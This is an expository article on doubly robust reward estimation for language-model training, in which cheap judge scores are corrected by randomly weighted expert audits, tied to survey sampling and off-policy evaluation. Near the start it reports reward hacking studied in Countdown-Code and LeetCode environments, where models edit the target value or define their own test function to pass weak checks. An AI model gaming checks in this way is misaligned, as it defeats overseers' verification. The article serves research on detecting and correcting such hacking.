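# Doubly robust training rewards: cheap judge scores corrected by random expert audits

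## Judges, expert audits and reward in policy training

Reinforcement learning improves a language model by sampling its answers to a prompt, scoring them, and shifting the model towards the answers that scored well. These scores are called rewards, and a training run needs many thousands of them. For most tasks, they can come from an automated judge or from an expert check, meaning a human specialist or an exhaustive test. An automated judge (another language model, a trained reward model, or a partial set of tests) is cheap enough to score every answer, but it makes mistakes, some of them systematic. Expert checks make far fewer mistakes but cost far more, so they can cover only a small share of the answers. The doubly robust reward uses the judge's score for every answer and sends a randomly chosen few for an expert check. For those few, it adds the difference between the expert's score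 and the judge's, multiplied by a weight. The name comes from statistics, where *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (2015) uses a model's prediction as a baseline and corrects it wherever real data exist.

Even infrequent systematic mistakes matter, because training rewards the model for exploiting them. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies two environments where this happens. In Countdown-Code, the model has to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target, and it writes the target into its own solution file. It can learn to pass the test by replacing that target with whatever its expression equals. In a LeetCode programming environment, the model can define its own test function, which the grader then runs. After 80 training steps with no strong check, 24.2 percent of the LeetCode outputs passed the weak check but failed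 the real tests. In Countdown-Code, the share was 25.4 percent after 32 steps.

### How a reward changes the policy

The model in training is the policy. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible output y, where an output is one complete response. Training adjusts the model's weights to raise the expected reward, which is the sum of π(y | x) r(y) over all outputs. Nobody can compute that sum, since there are far too many outputs, but its gradient (the direction in which it rises fastest) has a convenient form. Because ∇π equals π ∇ log π,

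∇ E[r] = E[ r(y) ∇ log π(y | x) ].

The right-hand side is an average, so we can estimate it by sampling an output and multiplying the gradient of its log-probability by its reward. This is the policy gradient. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, used the name REINFORCE for a slightly more general rule that multiplies by (r - b), the reward minus a baseline. He proved that the estimate stays correct on average for any baseline that does not depend on the sampled output.

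A wrong reward can cancel the training signal from a correct one. Suppose a prompt has two possible outputs, a correct one with probability 0.2 and a wrong one with probability 0.8, and the policy has a single weight that sets the log-odds of the correct one. The gradient of the log-probability is +0.8 for the correct output and -0.2 for the wrong one. With rewards of 1 for the correct output and 0 for the wrong one, the average gradient is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, which makes the correct output more likely. If the judge also gives the wrong output a 1, that output contributes 0.8 × (-0.2) = -0.16, so the average gradient is zero and the policy learns nothing on average.

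Because the reward enters the formula only as a multiplier, a noisy reward still gives the right update on average, as long as its average is right for each output. If its average is wrong for some kind of output, the reward pushes the policy the wrong way at every step, and more sampling does not correct the error.

### Group-relative advantages

Current training of language models mostly compares outputs with each other. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of outputs for the same prompt (64 in its own training runs) and uses the group's average reward as the baseline. This saves training a second large model to predict rewards. Each output's advantage, the number that takes the place of r in the update, is

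A = (r - group mean) / group standard deviation.

A positive advantage makes the output more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. If all rewards in a group are equal, the numerator and the denominator are both zero, so implementations guard against division by zero. *OR Else* (2026) does this by setting a small minimum value for the standard deviation.

If the judge accepts one of four outputs, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. Their mean is 0.25, so the centred advantages are 0.75 for the accepted output and -0.25 for each of the others. Dividing by the standard deviation of 0.5 (computed with n - 1) gives normalized advantages of 1.5 and -0.5. Now suppose the accepted output is wrong and an expert would have scored all four 0. Every advantage would then be zero, and the prompt would contribute nothing to the policy update. The judge's scores instead move the policy towards the wrong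 output and away from three others that are no worse.

Some training setups skip the division and use the centred advantage alone, and Li and colleagues analyze both forms. The centred form is easier to reason about. For a group of K outputs, it equals (K - 1)/K times the difference between the output's reward and the average of the *other* rewards, and that average is a valid baseline in Williams's sense. The centred form is also linear in the rewards, whereas with the division each reward also changes the denominator.

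### Bias, variance and inverse-probability weighting

The bias of an estimate is the difference between its average and the true value. A kitchen scale that reads 20 grams too heavy has a bias of 20 grams, and averaging a hundred weighings of the flour doesn't reduce it.

Variance is the average squared distance of an estimate from its own average. A reward that is always 1 has variance 0. A reward that is 20 one time in twenty and 0 otherwise also averages 1, but its variance is 0.05 × 19² + 0.95 × 1² = 19. Averaging over many independent draws reduces this kind of error, but only in proportion to the square root of the number of draws.

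Weighting by inverse probability gives an unbiased total from an uneven sample. Suppose a region has 900 small firms and 100 large ones, and a survey picks each small firm with probability 0.1 and each large firm with probability 0.5. The survey will reach about 90 small firms and 50 large ones, so large firms make up 36 percent of the sample but 10 percent of the region's firms. Counting each small firm ten times and each large firm twice restores the totals of 900 and 100. De Waal and Scholtus (2023), in *Survey Sampling During the Last 50 Years*, trace the method to a 1952 paper by Horvitz and Thompson and note that it requires every inclusion probability to be known and above zero.

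Some training methods for language models now use the same technique. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) audits each response with a fixed probability, and dividing by that probability gives an unbiased estimate of whether the response is a hack. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) uses unequal probabilities. A cheap screener flags suspicious answers, then a costly reviewer checks every flagged answer and checks each unflagged answer with probability ρ. Reviewed answers therefore have weight 1 if they were flagged and 1/ρ if they were not.

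### A running example

One training step might have 1,000 outputs, eight for each of 125 prompts. J is the judge's score and R is the expert's, both 0 or 1. An audit is an expert check of one output. Each output is audited at random with probability p = 0.05, and M is 1 if it is audited and 0 if not. The 1,000 outputs fall into three kinds.

| Kind of output | Number | J | R | Expected audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
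| Correct, accepted by the judge | 500 | 1 | 1 | 25 |
| Wrong, accepted by the judge | 100 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Wrong, rejected by the judge | 400 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The true mean reward is 0.5 and the judge's mean is 0.6, so the judge has a bias of 0.1.

The example assumes that the judge never rejects a correct output, as do Li and colleagues. This assumption is natural when the judge runs a subset of the expert's tests, because any output that passes the full set also passes the subset. It is less natural when the judge is a language model, which can reject correct outputs as well as accept incorrect ones.

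### Judge only

The simplest design uses J as the reward, without expert audits. The 100 wrongly accepted outputs then get the same reward as the 500 correct ones, so the update does not distinguish between them.

The average bias of 0.1 is a slightly misleading summary of the harm, because the judge scores 100 of the outputs a full point too high and the other 900 correctly. If those 100 share a feature that the policy can learn to produce, training will make the policy produce it more often. A judge that scored every output 0.1 too high would have the same average bias but do no damage, because subtracting the group mean would remove it.

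### Audited outputs only

The opposite design uses only the expert's scores. In its simplest form, each training step keeps the 50 or so audited outputs and discards the other 950, which wastes the computation spent generating them. The mean expert score is right on average, but a mean of 50 zero-or-one scores is typically off by about 0.07.

Group-relative training makes this worse. If each output in a group of eight is audited with probability p = 0.05, there is a 66 percent chance that none is audited and a 28 percent chance that exactly one is, which leaves no second expert score to compare it with. Only about 6 percent of prompts allow expert scores to be compared.

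Inverse-probability weighting uses all 1,000 outputs. The audit-only reward, MR/p, is 20 for an audited correct output and 0 for everything else. Its average for each output is exactly R, so it has zero bias. But, as in the variance example, a correct output gets the same 0 as a wrong one in 19 cases out of 20. Across the 500 correct outputs, the random choice of audits alone typically moves a step's mean reward by about 0.1. This error is as large as the judge bias that the weighting removes, although it changes sign from step to step and the judge's error does not.

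### Substitution

A third design looks like the obvious compromise: use the expert's score where there is one and the judge's everywhere else. The reward is

MR + (1 - M)J.

Averaging over the audit draw, for a given output, gives

pR + (1 - p)J = R + (1 - p)(J - R).

The last term is the bias, which equals the judge's own error multiplied by (1 - p). With p = 0.05, substitution leaves 95 percent of that error in place. Of the 100 wrongly accepted outputs, the audits catch about five and set their rewards to 0. The other 95 keep a reward of 1, so the step's mean reward is 0.595 when the true value is 0.5. With centred advantages, the whole expected update is 5 percent the expert's update and 95 percent the judge's.

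So substitution uses the full audit budget and removes a twentieth of the judge's bias. Each caught output corrects only itself, while each sampled firm in the survey example represented others like it. Reducing the bias to a tenth of the judge's would require auditing nine outputs in ten. Li and colleagues define a design called random items, which is the same as substitution when a caught hack gets the score of an ordinary failure. Their experiments audited 33 and 28 percent of the accepted outputs, and at those rates substitution would leave 67 and 72 percent of the judge's error. The corrected reward, J + (M/p)(R - J), differs by multiplying the expert's disagreement by 1/p, so that each caught output counts for twenty.

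Researchers still substitute predicted rewards for true ones, and this can work well. In *MemReward*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) train policies with true rewards on 20 percent of the training prompts and predicted rewards on the rest, without any weighting. Their judge is a graph neural network, a model that passes information between linked items, in this case prompts, reasoning traces and answers. Similar prompts are linked to each other. They train the judge on labelled outputs from the initial policy, freeze it, and convert its prediction for each unlabelled output to a 0 or a 1.

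Unlike random audits of individual outputs, this design labels whole prompts, which the researchers split at random beforehand. All eight outputs for a labelled prompt get true rewards, and all eight for an unlabelled prompt get predictions. No group mixes the two kinds of score, which avoids the problem of lone audited outputs. Averaged over the random split, substitution still leaves four fifths of the predictor's average error in the reward when p = 0.2.

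On ten benchmarks and six random seeds, Luo and colleagues report the following average scores for two sizes of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model.

| Rewards in training | 1.5B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| True rewards on 20 percent, the rest dropped | 62.72 | 75.67 |
| True rewards on 20 percent, predictions on the rest | 68.10 | 77.02 |
| True rewards on everything | 70.47 | 79.12 |

On validation data, the predictor that achieved this missed about 30 percent of the correct outputs, and about 28 percent of the outputs it marked correct were wrong. It made nearly as many false positives as false negatives, unlike the judge in the running example.

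A further test with the 1.5B model separates noise from bias rather well. Luo and colleagues flipped each predicted reward at random with a set probability. Flipping 30 percent of them lowered performance by 0.72 points, and flipping half lowered it by 1.01. Flipping 70 percent, which makes the predictions wrong more often than right, lowered it by 10 points, and flipping 90 percent lowered it by 21.

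The result at one half is odd, though, because a prediction flipped with probability one half carries no information, yet a loss of 1.01 points would still leave the policy about four points above the one trained on labelled prompts alone. Some of the gain from substitution must therefore come from something other than the information in the predictions. It may come from the number of prompts, since the labelled-only policy repeats about 1,100 while the others see about 5,500, but the experiment does not show whether this is the cause.

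Random flips average out. Substitution does little to correct systematic prediction bias or the errors that arise when a policy learns to exploit the predictor, and Luo and colleagues place both outside the scope of their study.

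## How the corrected reward is built

Substitution leaves most of the judge's bias in place. The corrected reward removes it on average by giving each audit's finding the weight 1/p:

corrected reward = J + (M/p)(R - J).

The judge first scores all 1,000 outputs, giving each a J. A random number generator then draws M separately for each output, which selects about 50 of them. An expert scores those outputs, and for each one the training code multiplies the gap R - J by 1/0.05 = 20 and adds the result to J. For the rest, M is 0, which makes the correction zero, so the reward stays at J and no expert score is needed.

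If the expert agrees with the judge, the gap is zero and the audit does not change the reward. If the judge accepted a wrong output, the gap is -1 and the reward becomes 1 - 20 = -19. The table lists these values beside those of the audit-only reward, MR/p.

| Kind of output | Corrected reward, no audit | Corrected reward, audit | Audit-only reward, no audit | Audit-only reward, audit | Average of either reward |
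|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, accepted by the judge | 1 | 1 | 0 | 20 | 1 |
| Wrong, accepted by the judge | 1 | -19 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, rejected by the judge | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct, rejected by the judge (none in the example) | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 1 |

A wrongly accepted output has a 1 in 20 chance of being audited. It gets a reward of 1 if it isn't audited and -19 if it is, so its average reward is 0, the expert's score. In a typical step, five of the 100 wrongly accepted outputs are audited. Their rewards total -95, which cancels the 95 points from the other 95, so only the 500 points from the correct outputs remain and the step's mean reward is 0.5. If four are audited instead, the mean is 0.52, and if six are, it is 0.48.

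Both rewards have the right average for every kind of output. The random choice of which outputs to audit affects the audit-only reward for every correct output, but it affects the corrected reward only when the judge and expert disagree. In about 45 of the 50 audits, the expert agrees with the judge's score.

The scores can take values other than 0 and 1. Li and colleagues write the reward of a caught hack as a + (c - a)/p, where a is the reward for passing the judge and c is the reward that a hack should receive on average. Setting a = 1, c = 0 and p = 0.05 gives the -19 in the table. In their Countdown-Code runs, a pass earns 1.2, a well-formed failure earns 0.2, and p is 0.28. Treating a hack like any other failure would give a caught hack 1.2 - 1/0.28 = -2.37. Their main runs instead use c = -0.8, which is as far below the failure reward as a pass is above it, so a caught hack gets -5.94.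 R is therefore partly a design choice, and the weighting makes the average reward equal whatever value the designer picks. The matching choice in the running example would be R = -1 for a wrongly accepted output, and a caught one would get -39.

When the judge errs only by accepting wrong outputs, the corrected reward is the judge's score minus M/p for each hack. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* uses the same weighted count of hacks but does not change the reward. Its method, projected audit correction, estimates the direction that makes hacks more likely, removes the part that overlaps with the reward's own gradient, and moves the policy in the opposite direction to what remains. The paper tested this on a task where the model had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules and the verifier checked only the last two digits. A small model, Qwen2-0.5B, reached 97.2 percent correct when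 every accepted response was audited and 95.2 percent when a quarter were.

### The judge weight

The corrected reward takes the judge's score at face value until an audit says otherwise. A judge weight λ makes this adjustable:

λJ + (M/p)(R - λJ).

This is the corrected reward when λ = 1. Setting λ = 0 removes the judge's score and leaves the audit-only reward, MR/p. At λ = 0.5, an accepted correct output gets 0.5 without an audit and 0.5 + 20 × 0.5 = 10.5 with one, which averages to 1. A wrongly accepted output gets 0.5 without an audit and -9.5 with one, which averages to 0.

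The averages stay the same because of how J enters the formula. Collecting its terms gives

MR/p + λJ(1 - M/p).

The factor (1 - M/p) is 1 for an unaudited output and -19 for an audited one, and it averages to zero. So for any fixed λ, adding the judge's score can change the noise in the audit-only reward but not its average. Statisticians call such an added term a control variate. Its average is known, and if it is correlated with the target, it cancels some of the target's noise.

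*PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) introduced a weight of this kind because inaccurate predictions can make an estimate worse than one that ignores them. The best λ depends on how closely the judge's scores track the expert's.

### Ancestors in statistics

Both rewards come from survey sampling. The Horvitz-Thompson estimator of a population total, as *Direct domain estimation via regression-tree-assisted estimators in the production of official statistics* (2026) writes it, is

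estimated total = Σ y_i / π_i, summed over the sampled units,

where y_i is the value for unit i and π_i is its probability of entering the sample. The audit-only reward is one term of this sum, with R as the value and p as the probability. M is 0 for the units outside the sample, which removes them.

Surveys often come with something extra, such as a register that allows a rough prediction for every unit. The difference estimator, which Cassel, Särndal and Wretman proposed in 1976, uses it. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (2026) gives the version for a mean, with N units, n of them sampled, and a prediction Ŷ for each:

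estimated mean = (1/N) Σ Ŷ_i over all units + (1/n) Σ (Y_i - Ŷ_i) over the sampled units.

In the running example, the judge's mean is 0.6. Among 50 audits, five have a gap of -1, so the average gap is -0.1 and the estimate is 0.5.

This version of the difference estimator divides by the number of units actually sampled, while the corrected reward divides by the expected number. If a step has only 40 audits and four of them find a wrongly accepted output, the difference estimator still gives 0.6 - 0.1 = 0.5, but the mean corrected reward is 0.52. The two agree exactly when the number of audits per step is fixed. According to *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (2026), fixing the sample size never makes the estimate of a mean noisier in large samples, and can make it much less noisy.

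The judge weight also has a precedent in survey statistics. The generalized regression estimator multiplies the predictions by a coefficient, which the statistician gets by regressing the true values on the predictions in the sample.

Research on missing data arrived at the same formula from another direction. An unaudited output has an expert score in principle, but nobody has observed it. Augmented inverse-probability weighting, from work by Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao in 1994, predicts each missing outcome and then adds the weighted error of the prediction wherever the outcome is known. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, describe their own estimator as essentially this one. They average the following quantity over all data points:

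f(X) + (Y - f(X)) ξ/π(X).

Here f is a machine-learning model's prediction, Y is the true label, and ξ is 1 if the researchers collect that label. They collect it with probability π(X). Replacing f with J, Y with R, ξ with M and π(X) with p gives the corrected reward. They wanted to spend a limited labelling budget on the points where the model is least certain, so π varies from point to point, as p can vary from output to output.

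Zrnic and Candès were building on prediction-powered inference. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, had in mind scientists with abundant predictions, such as protein structures from a model, and few laboratory measurements. Their estimate of a mean is

(1/N) Σ f(X̃_i) over the unlabelled points - (1/n) Σ (f(X_i) - Y_i) over the labelled points.

"Prediction-Powered Inference" calls the second average the rectifier and acknowledges that this estimator of a mean is the difference estimator. The paper's contribution was to extend the idea to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities, with valid confidence intervals and no assumptions about the model that makes the predictions.

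A value of λ taken from this literature needs to be converted before it is used as the judge weight, because the first average above covers only the unlabelled points (the 950 unaudited outputs in the running example), while the corrected reward uses the judge's score for all 1,000. *PPI++* gives the conversion. With 50 audits in 1,000, a judge weight of 1 corresponds to λ = 950/1,000 = 0.95.

### From one average to a thousand rewards

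Training requires a reward for each output, not just the single overall estimate that a survey produces. Subtracting the judge's average bias of 0.1 from all 1,000 rewards would correct their mean but would not change any centred advantage. The corrected reward instead applies each correction to the output where the expert found the error.

The policy gradient with the corrected reward is still a difference estimator, but it estimates the average of R ∇ log π over the outputs. For each output, the judge's score gives a prediction of this product, J ∇ log π, and the audits give the weighted gap, (M/p)(R - J) ∇ log π. Their sum is the corrected reward times ∇ log π.

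Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues take a similar step for quantities other than means. For a quantity defined by minimizing a loss, their rectifier is the average difference between the gradient computed with true labels and the gradient computed with predictions. *Stochastic Gradient Optimization with Model-Assisted Sampling* (2026) applies survey estimators to ordinary training, where the gradient for each data point takes a lot of computation. A model predicts every gradient, and exact gradients for a small sample of points correct the prediction. If the model predicts zero everywhere and all points are equally likely to be sampled, the estimate is the usual average over a random batch.

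### Off-policy evaluation, term by term

In *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, Dudík, Erhan, Langford and Li study contextual bandits, problems in which a system observes a context, chooses one action, and observes only that action's reward. A news site, for example, chooses one story for each visitor and records whether the visitor clicks on it, but can't record whether they would have clicked on a different one. Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a new policy for choosing stories would have done, using logs from the old policy.

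For each logged visit, with context x, action a and reward r, the doubly robust estimator computes

r̂(x, ν) + [ν(a | x) / μ̂(a | x)] (r - r̂(x, a)),

and then averages over visits. The new policy is ν, and μ̂ is the best available estimate of the probabilities that the old policy used. The reward model r̂ predicts the reward of any action, and r̂(x, ν) is its prediction averaged over the actions that the new policy would take.

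Suppose the old policy showed a sports story with probability 0.1, and the site wants to know how many clicks it would get by always showing that story. Each visit where the old policy showed the sports story gets a weight of 1/0.1 = 10. Every other visit gets a weight of 0, because the new policy would never have shown the logged story, so the estimate for that visit is just the model's prediction.

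An audit lottery has the same structure. The "action" is the decision to audit an output, and the "new policy" audits every output.

| Off-policy evaluation | Audited training |
|---|---|
| Context x | A prompt together with the policy's output |
| Logged action a | Audit or no audit (M = 1 or M = 0) |
| Old policy μ | Audit with probability p |
| New policy ν | Audit every output |
| Observed reward r | Expert score R, visible only after an audit |
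| Reward model r̂ | Judge's score J |
| Weight ν/μ̂ | 1/p after an audit, 0 otherwise, which is M/p |

Since the new policy always audits, r̂(x, ν) is J, the judge's prediction of the expert's score. Substituting the right-hand column into the estimator gives J + (M/p)(R - J). Its average estimates the mean score experts would have given if they had checked every output.

The judge-only reward corresponds to what Dudík and colleagues call the direct method, in which an analyst relies on the reward model alone. The audit-only reward corresponds to inverse propensity scoring, which results from setting r̂ to zero in the doubly robust estimator.

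The two settings differ in how accurately the weights are known. Dudík and colleagues note that engineering constraints in web search and advertising rarely allow a perfect estimate of the old policy's probabilities, so they want an estimator that stays unbiased if either the reward model or the estimated probabilities are right. They also describe a better case, "perfect logging", in which the system records the probability of each action as it acts. Audits can always have perfect logging because the training code sets p.

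### The audit weight and the policy ratio

In this mapping, the language model's output is part of the context, and the action is the decision whether to audit. The weight 1/p does not depend on how likely the model was to write that output. It is easy to confuse with another weight used in training that does, because both are ratios of probabilities.

The policy ratio appears when training reuses outputs. As *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) describes it, GRPO samples each group from an old copy of the policy and then updates the current one. If the trainer makes several updates on one batch, the policy has already changed by the second. Li and colleagues, for instance, make two updates per step in Countdown-Code and one in LeetCode. The policy ratio makes up for the change:

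w = π_new(y | x) / π_old(y | x).

An output that the new policy would write 1.5 times as often counts 1.5 times as much. In the simplest form, the ratio multiplies the whole reward, and the audit weight stays inside:

w [J + (M/p)(R - J)].

With w = 1.5, a wrongly accepted output contributes 1.5 without an audit and 1.5 × (-19) = -28.5 with one, and its average contribution is still 0. Multiplying only the correction by w would make the average 1 + 1.5 × (0 - 1) = -0.5 instead of 0. For the first update after sampling, w is 1 and only the audit weight remains.

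In practice, GRPO computes the ratio w separately for each token (a word or piece of a word) and clips it to limit the incentive to move far from the old policy in one step. Li and colleagues set the clipping range at 0.2 on either side of 1. Clipping w does not shrink the factor of 20 in the reward.

Sometimes it does make sense to put the ratio on the correction alone. Judge scores are cheap, so a trainer can sample fresh outputs from the current policy and have the judge score them, while old audits supply the corrections. The estimate of the current policy's mean expert score is then

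average of J over fresh outputs + average of w(M/p)(R - J) over old outputs.

The fresh outputs already come from the right policy and need no ratio. If an old audited output has w = 1.5, its gap gets a total weight of 1.5 × 20 = 30. This design reuses expensive expert scores, but because the weights multiply, an output that has become much more common since its audit can have a very large influence.

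### Alignment methods with the same name

Several methods for training language models on human preferences are also called doubly robust. Like the corrected reward, they add a weighted error to a prediction, but their weight is a policy ratio and they protect against different mistakes.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, start from pairs of responses. For each prompt X, a reference policy has written two responses, Y1 and Y2, and a person has picked the better one. Z is 1 if the person preferred Y1 and 0 otherwise. The goal is to estimate how often a new policy π would beat the reference policy. A preference model ĝ predicts the probability that a person prefers one response to another. The estimator lets ĝ compare responses sampled from the new policy with Y1 and Y2, averages the results, and adds the correction

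½ [π(Y1 | X)/π̂_ref(Y1 | X) - π(Y2 | X)/π̂_ref(Y2 | X)] (Z - ĝ(X, Y1, Y2)).

If the person preferred Y1 and the model had given this a probability of 0.7, the error is 1 - 0.7 = 0.3. If the new policy is 1.5 times as likely as the reference policy to write Y1 and half as likely to write Y2, the correction is ½ × (1.5 - 0.5) × 0.3 = 0.15. The Y2 term is subtracted because each pair is used twice, once for each response, and a preference for Y1 is evidence against Y2.

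Every pair in this data already has a human label, so there is no audit draw and no p. The data lack human judgments of the new policy's responses, and the ratio extrapolates to those. If the reference policy is unknown, for example because several models wrote the responses, researchers have to estimate it as π̂_ref. The estimated preference probability converges to the true one if either the preference model or the reference policy is right. Xu and colleagues contrast this with common preference-training methods. Those based on PPO (proximal policy optimization) depend heavily on the reward model, and those based on DPO (direct preference optimization) depend on the reference policy. Their implementation clips the ratios to avoid extreme values, much as GRPO does.

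Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024), in *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem*, work with single texts and numerical reactions to them, such as ratings. Crowdsourcing platforms assign texts to readers at random, from a known distribution P_R. To estimate the average reaction to texts from a new model f, they train an outcome model ĝ that predicts reactions, and compute

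average of [P_f(X)/P_R(X)] (Y - ĝ(X)) over the readers' texts + average of [P_f(X̃)/P_0(X̃)] ĝ(X̃) over generated texts.

The generated texts X̃ come from a fixed language model with distribution P_0, so researchers do not have to sample new ones each time f changes. This resembles the design with fresh judge scores and old audits, because the outcome model can score any number of generated texts and real readers correct it on a limited set. However, the random draw here decides which text a reader sees, while an audit draw decides whether an expert sees an output at all.

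Lin and colleagues prove that their estimate is unbiased if either P_R or the outcome model is correct. In a randomized experiment, P_R is known, so the outcome model can be wrong without biasing the estimate. Similarly, the audit probability p is known when the training code sets it, so the corrected reward is right on average even if the judge scores are wrong.

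## When the corrected reward is unbiased

Take one finished output. Its judge score J and its expert score R are fixed numbers, even though nobody has seen R yet, and only the audit draw M is left to chance. M is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so M/p averages 1. Therefore

E[J + (M/p)(R - J)] = J + (R - J) = R.

The judge's score J cancels, so the average is R however accurate J is, even if J comes from a coin flip. A bad judge makes the reward noisier but doesn't bias it.

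### From one reward to the policy gradient

Each output contributes its corrected reward times ∇ log π(y | x) to the policy gradient. For a given policy and output, ∇ log π is fixed, so averaging over the audit draw gives R ∇ log π. Averaging that over the outputs the policy might write gives ∇ E[R], the same gradient as if experts audited every output.

In the earlier example with two possible outputs, the judge accepted both, so the wrong output's contribution of -0.16 to the gradient cancelled the correct one's +0.16. With the corrected reward and p = 0.05, the wrong output still contributes -0.16 when it isn't audited, but it contributes 0.8 × (-0.2) × (-19) = 3.04 when it is. Its average contribution is 0.95 × (-0.16) + 0.05 × 3.04 = 0, which brings the average gradient back to 0.16.

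Centred advantages preserve this result because subtracting a group mean is a linear operation. Li and colleagues prove more generally that, with centred advantages, the audit design affects the expected gradient only through the product of each hack's audit probability and the change in its reward when an audit catches it. In the running example, this product is 0.05 × (-20) = -1, the same as for a full audit that lowers the reward from 1 to 0. The draws for different outputs don't have to be independent, so a trainer could audit all eight outputs for a prompt with probability 0.05, and otherwise none of them, without changing the expected update.

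"Unbiased" here means that the expected update is the same as under a full expert audit. The training algorithm can still be biased. *ABC-Align* (2026), a paper on combining predicted and human labels in alignment, notes that GRPO's group-relative advantage is a biased gradient estimator. With the corrected reward, even the centred form still shrinks the expected gradient to 7/8 of its size in a group of eight, because the group mean includes the output's own reward.

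The result also holds only for a fixed policy. After one update, the policy depends on which outputs were audited, and averaging over many training runs need not give the policy that full audits would have produced. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* shows that its audit correction reduces hacks at the right expected rate for the current policy, but also notes that a single batch can produce an update direction that does not reduce them at all.

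The proof relies on six conditions:

- The audit probability is above zero for every output that the judge might score wrongly.
- The p in the formula is the true audit probability.
- The draw does not depend on the expert score that the audit would reveal.
- The judge and λ do not depend on the current batch's audits, or they come from separate folds of the data.
- The policy writes the output without knowing whether an audit will follow.
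- The reward enters the update linearly.

### A wrong audit probability

Suppose the training code divides by p' when the true audit probability is p. Then M/p' averages p/p', and the expected reward is

J + (p/p')(R - J) = R + (1 - p/p')(J - R).

The bias is therefore (1 - p/p')(J - R), the relative error in the recorded probability times the judge's error. It is zero if either the recorded probability or the judge is right, which is what "doubly robust" means here. If both are wrong, the remaining bias can still be small. For example, if the true probability is 10 percent below the recorded one for every output, 10 percent of the judge's error stays in the reward.

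*Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* derives the same product for contextual bandits. The bias of the judge-only reward is the judge's full error, J - R, and the bias of the audit-only reward is -(1 - p/p')R. A wrong audit probability therefore biases the audit-only reward for every correct output, but biases the corrected reward only where the judge is wrong.

Missing audits are an easy way to get a wrong probability. Suppose the code sends 5 percent of outputs to experts, only 4 percent come back, and the code treats a missing score as if there had been no audit. It still multiplies each gap by 20. A wrongly accepted output now has an expected reward of

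0.96 × 1 + 0.04 × (-19) = 0.2,

which is also what the bias formula gives, since 1 - 0.04/0.05 = 0.2. The step's mean reward is 0.52 instead of 0.5, so a fifth of the judge's bias has returned. The audit-only reward does worse here. It gives each correct output 0.8 on average, and the step's mean falls to 0.4.

If the missing scores are a random fifth of the audits, dividing by 0.04 removes the bias. A caught output then gets a reward of 1 - 25 = -24, and wrongly accepted outputs again average 0.

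But experts may have reasons for leaving some outputs unscored. Of the 50 audits in a typical step, five fall on wrongly accepted outputs. Suppose these are convincing and slow to check, so the experts return only two of the five but 38 of the other 45. The overall return rate is still 40 out of 50, but the true audit probability for wrongly accepted outputs is 0.02. Dividing by 0.04 therefore gives them an expected reward of 1 - 0.02/0.04 = 0.5. We can't detect this from the returned scores, because two errors in 40 audits is what we would expect from a judge that is wrong 5 percent of the time, when the real figure is 10 percent.

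This breaks the condition that the draw must not depend on the unseen expert score. If the return rate depended only on length or topic, the code could estimate the rate for each length or topic and divide by the right probability. If it depends on whether the answer is wrong, among answers that otherwise look alike, the code has no data to estimate it. It is safer to reassign the missing outputs to other experts and delay the update until every score is in.

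Letting experts choose what to check can cause the opposite error. If they are good at spotting suspicious answers, a wrongly accepted output might have a 10 percent chance of an audit while the code assumes 5 percent. Its expected reward is then 1 - 0.1/0.05 = -1 instead of the intended 0.

### Why a known lottery is different

When the training code itself randomly selects which outputs to audit, p' equals p. The bias formula then multiplies the judge's error by zero, so the corrected reward is unbiased however large that error is.

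Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, use this property to measure how often AI agents succeed at their tasks. A model predicts the human label for every episode (one attempt at a task), and humans label a random sample. The estimator averages the same expression as the corrected reward over all episodes. They prove that it is "design-unbiased", meaning that for any number of episodes, its average over the random audit draws is exactly the mean human label for those episodes, even if the prediction model is wrong. The proof assumes that each episode is drawn independently with a known, positive probability, and that its prediction never uses its own label.

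*Doubly robust training rewards* compares this with a common shortcut, which measures the judge's error rates once on a labelled sample and uses them to adjust every agent's score. The shortcut fails when the judge's errors depend on what an agent does. The paper cites, but did not rerun, an earlier analysis of AgentRewardBench, a benchmark of web agents. In that analysis, three judges recognized 84 to 88 percent of the true successes among the shortest third of episodes, but only 18 to 48 percent among the longest.

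In the researchers' own simulation with four agents, the shortcut had a bias of up to 0.245 and never produced the correct ranking in 250 repetitions. Random audits kept the bias below 0.003. A more detailed adjustment, with separate error rates for 48 kinds of episode, needed a lot of data. Its average error was 0.188 with 600 labels and still 0.077 with 4,800, while randomly auditing 12 percent of the episodes gave an error of about 0.02. The data are partly synthetic, and the researchers say a test with real agents and live judges is still needed.

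The policy changes during training, so judge error rates measured on last week's outputs may not apply to this week's. A correction based on a new random audit does not depend on those earlier error rates.

### Estimated probabilities

Human ratings often come from whoever was available rather than from a random sample. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse et al., 2025) studies this case. It estimates the average rating that a target population, such as the users of a health chatbot, would give to a system's responses. The available ratings come from other people, on a different mix of conversations, and some raters drop out. The judge is a language model prompted to answer as a person with particular demographic characteristics.

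A second model predicts human ratings from the judge's ratings and from features of the rater and the conversation. The estimator averages these predictions over the target population and adds the weighted errors on the human ratings. Each weight is

(how much more common this rater and conversation are in the target population) / (probability that the rater finishes).

Nobody knows either part, so the researchers have to estimate the weights from data, and neither factor in the bias is then exactly zero. Their confidence intervals are valid if the product of the two errors shrinks faster than 1/√N, where N is the sample size. This is easier than making each error shrink that fast. Leaving constants aside, 1/√N is 1 percent for a sample of 10,000, and two errors of 10 percent have a product of 1 percent.

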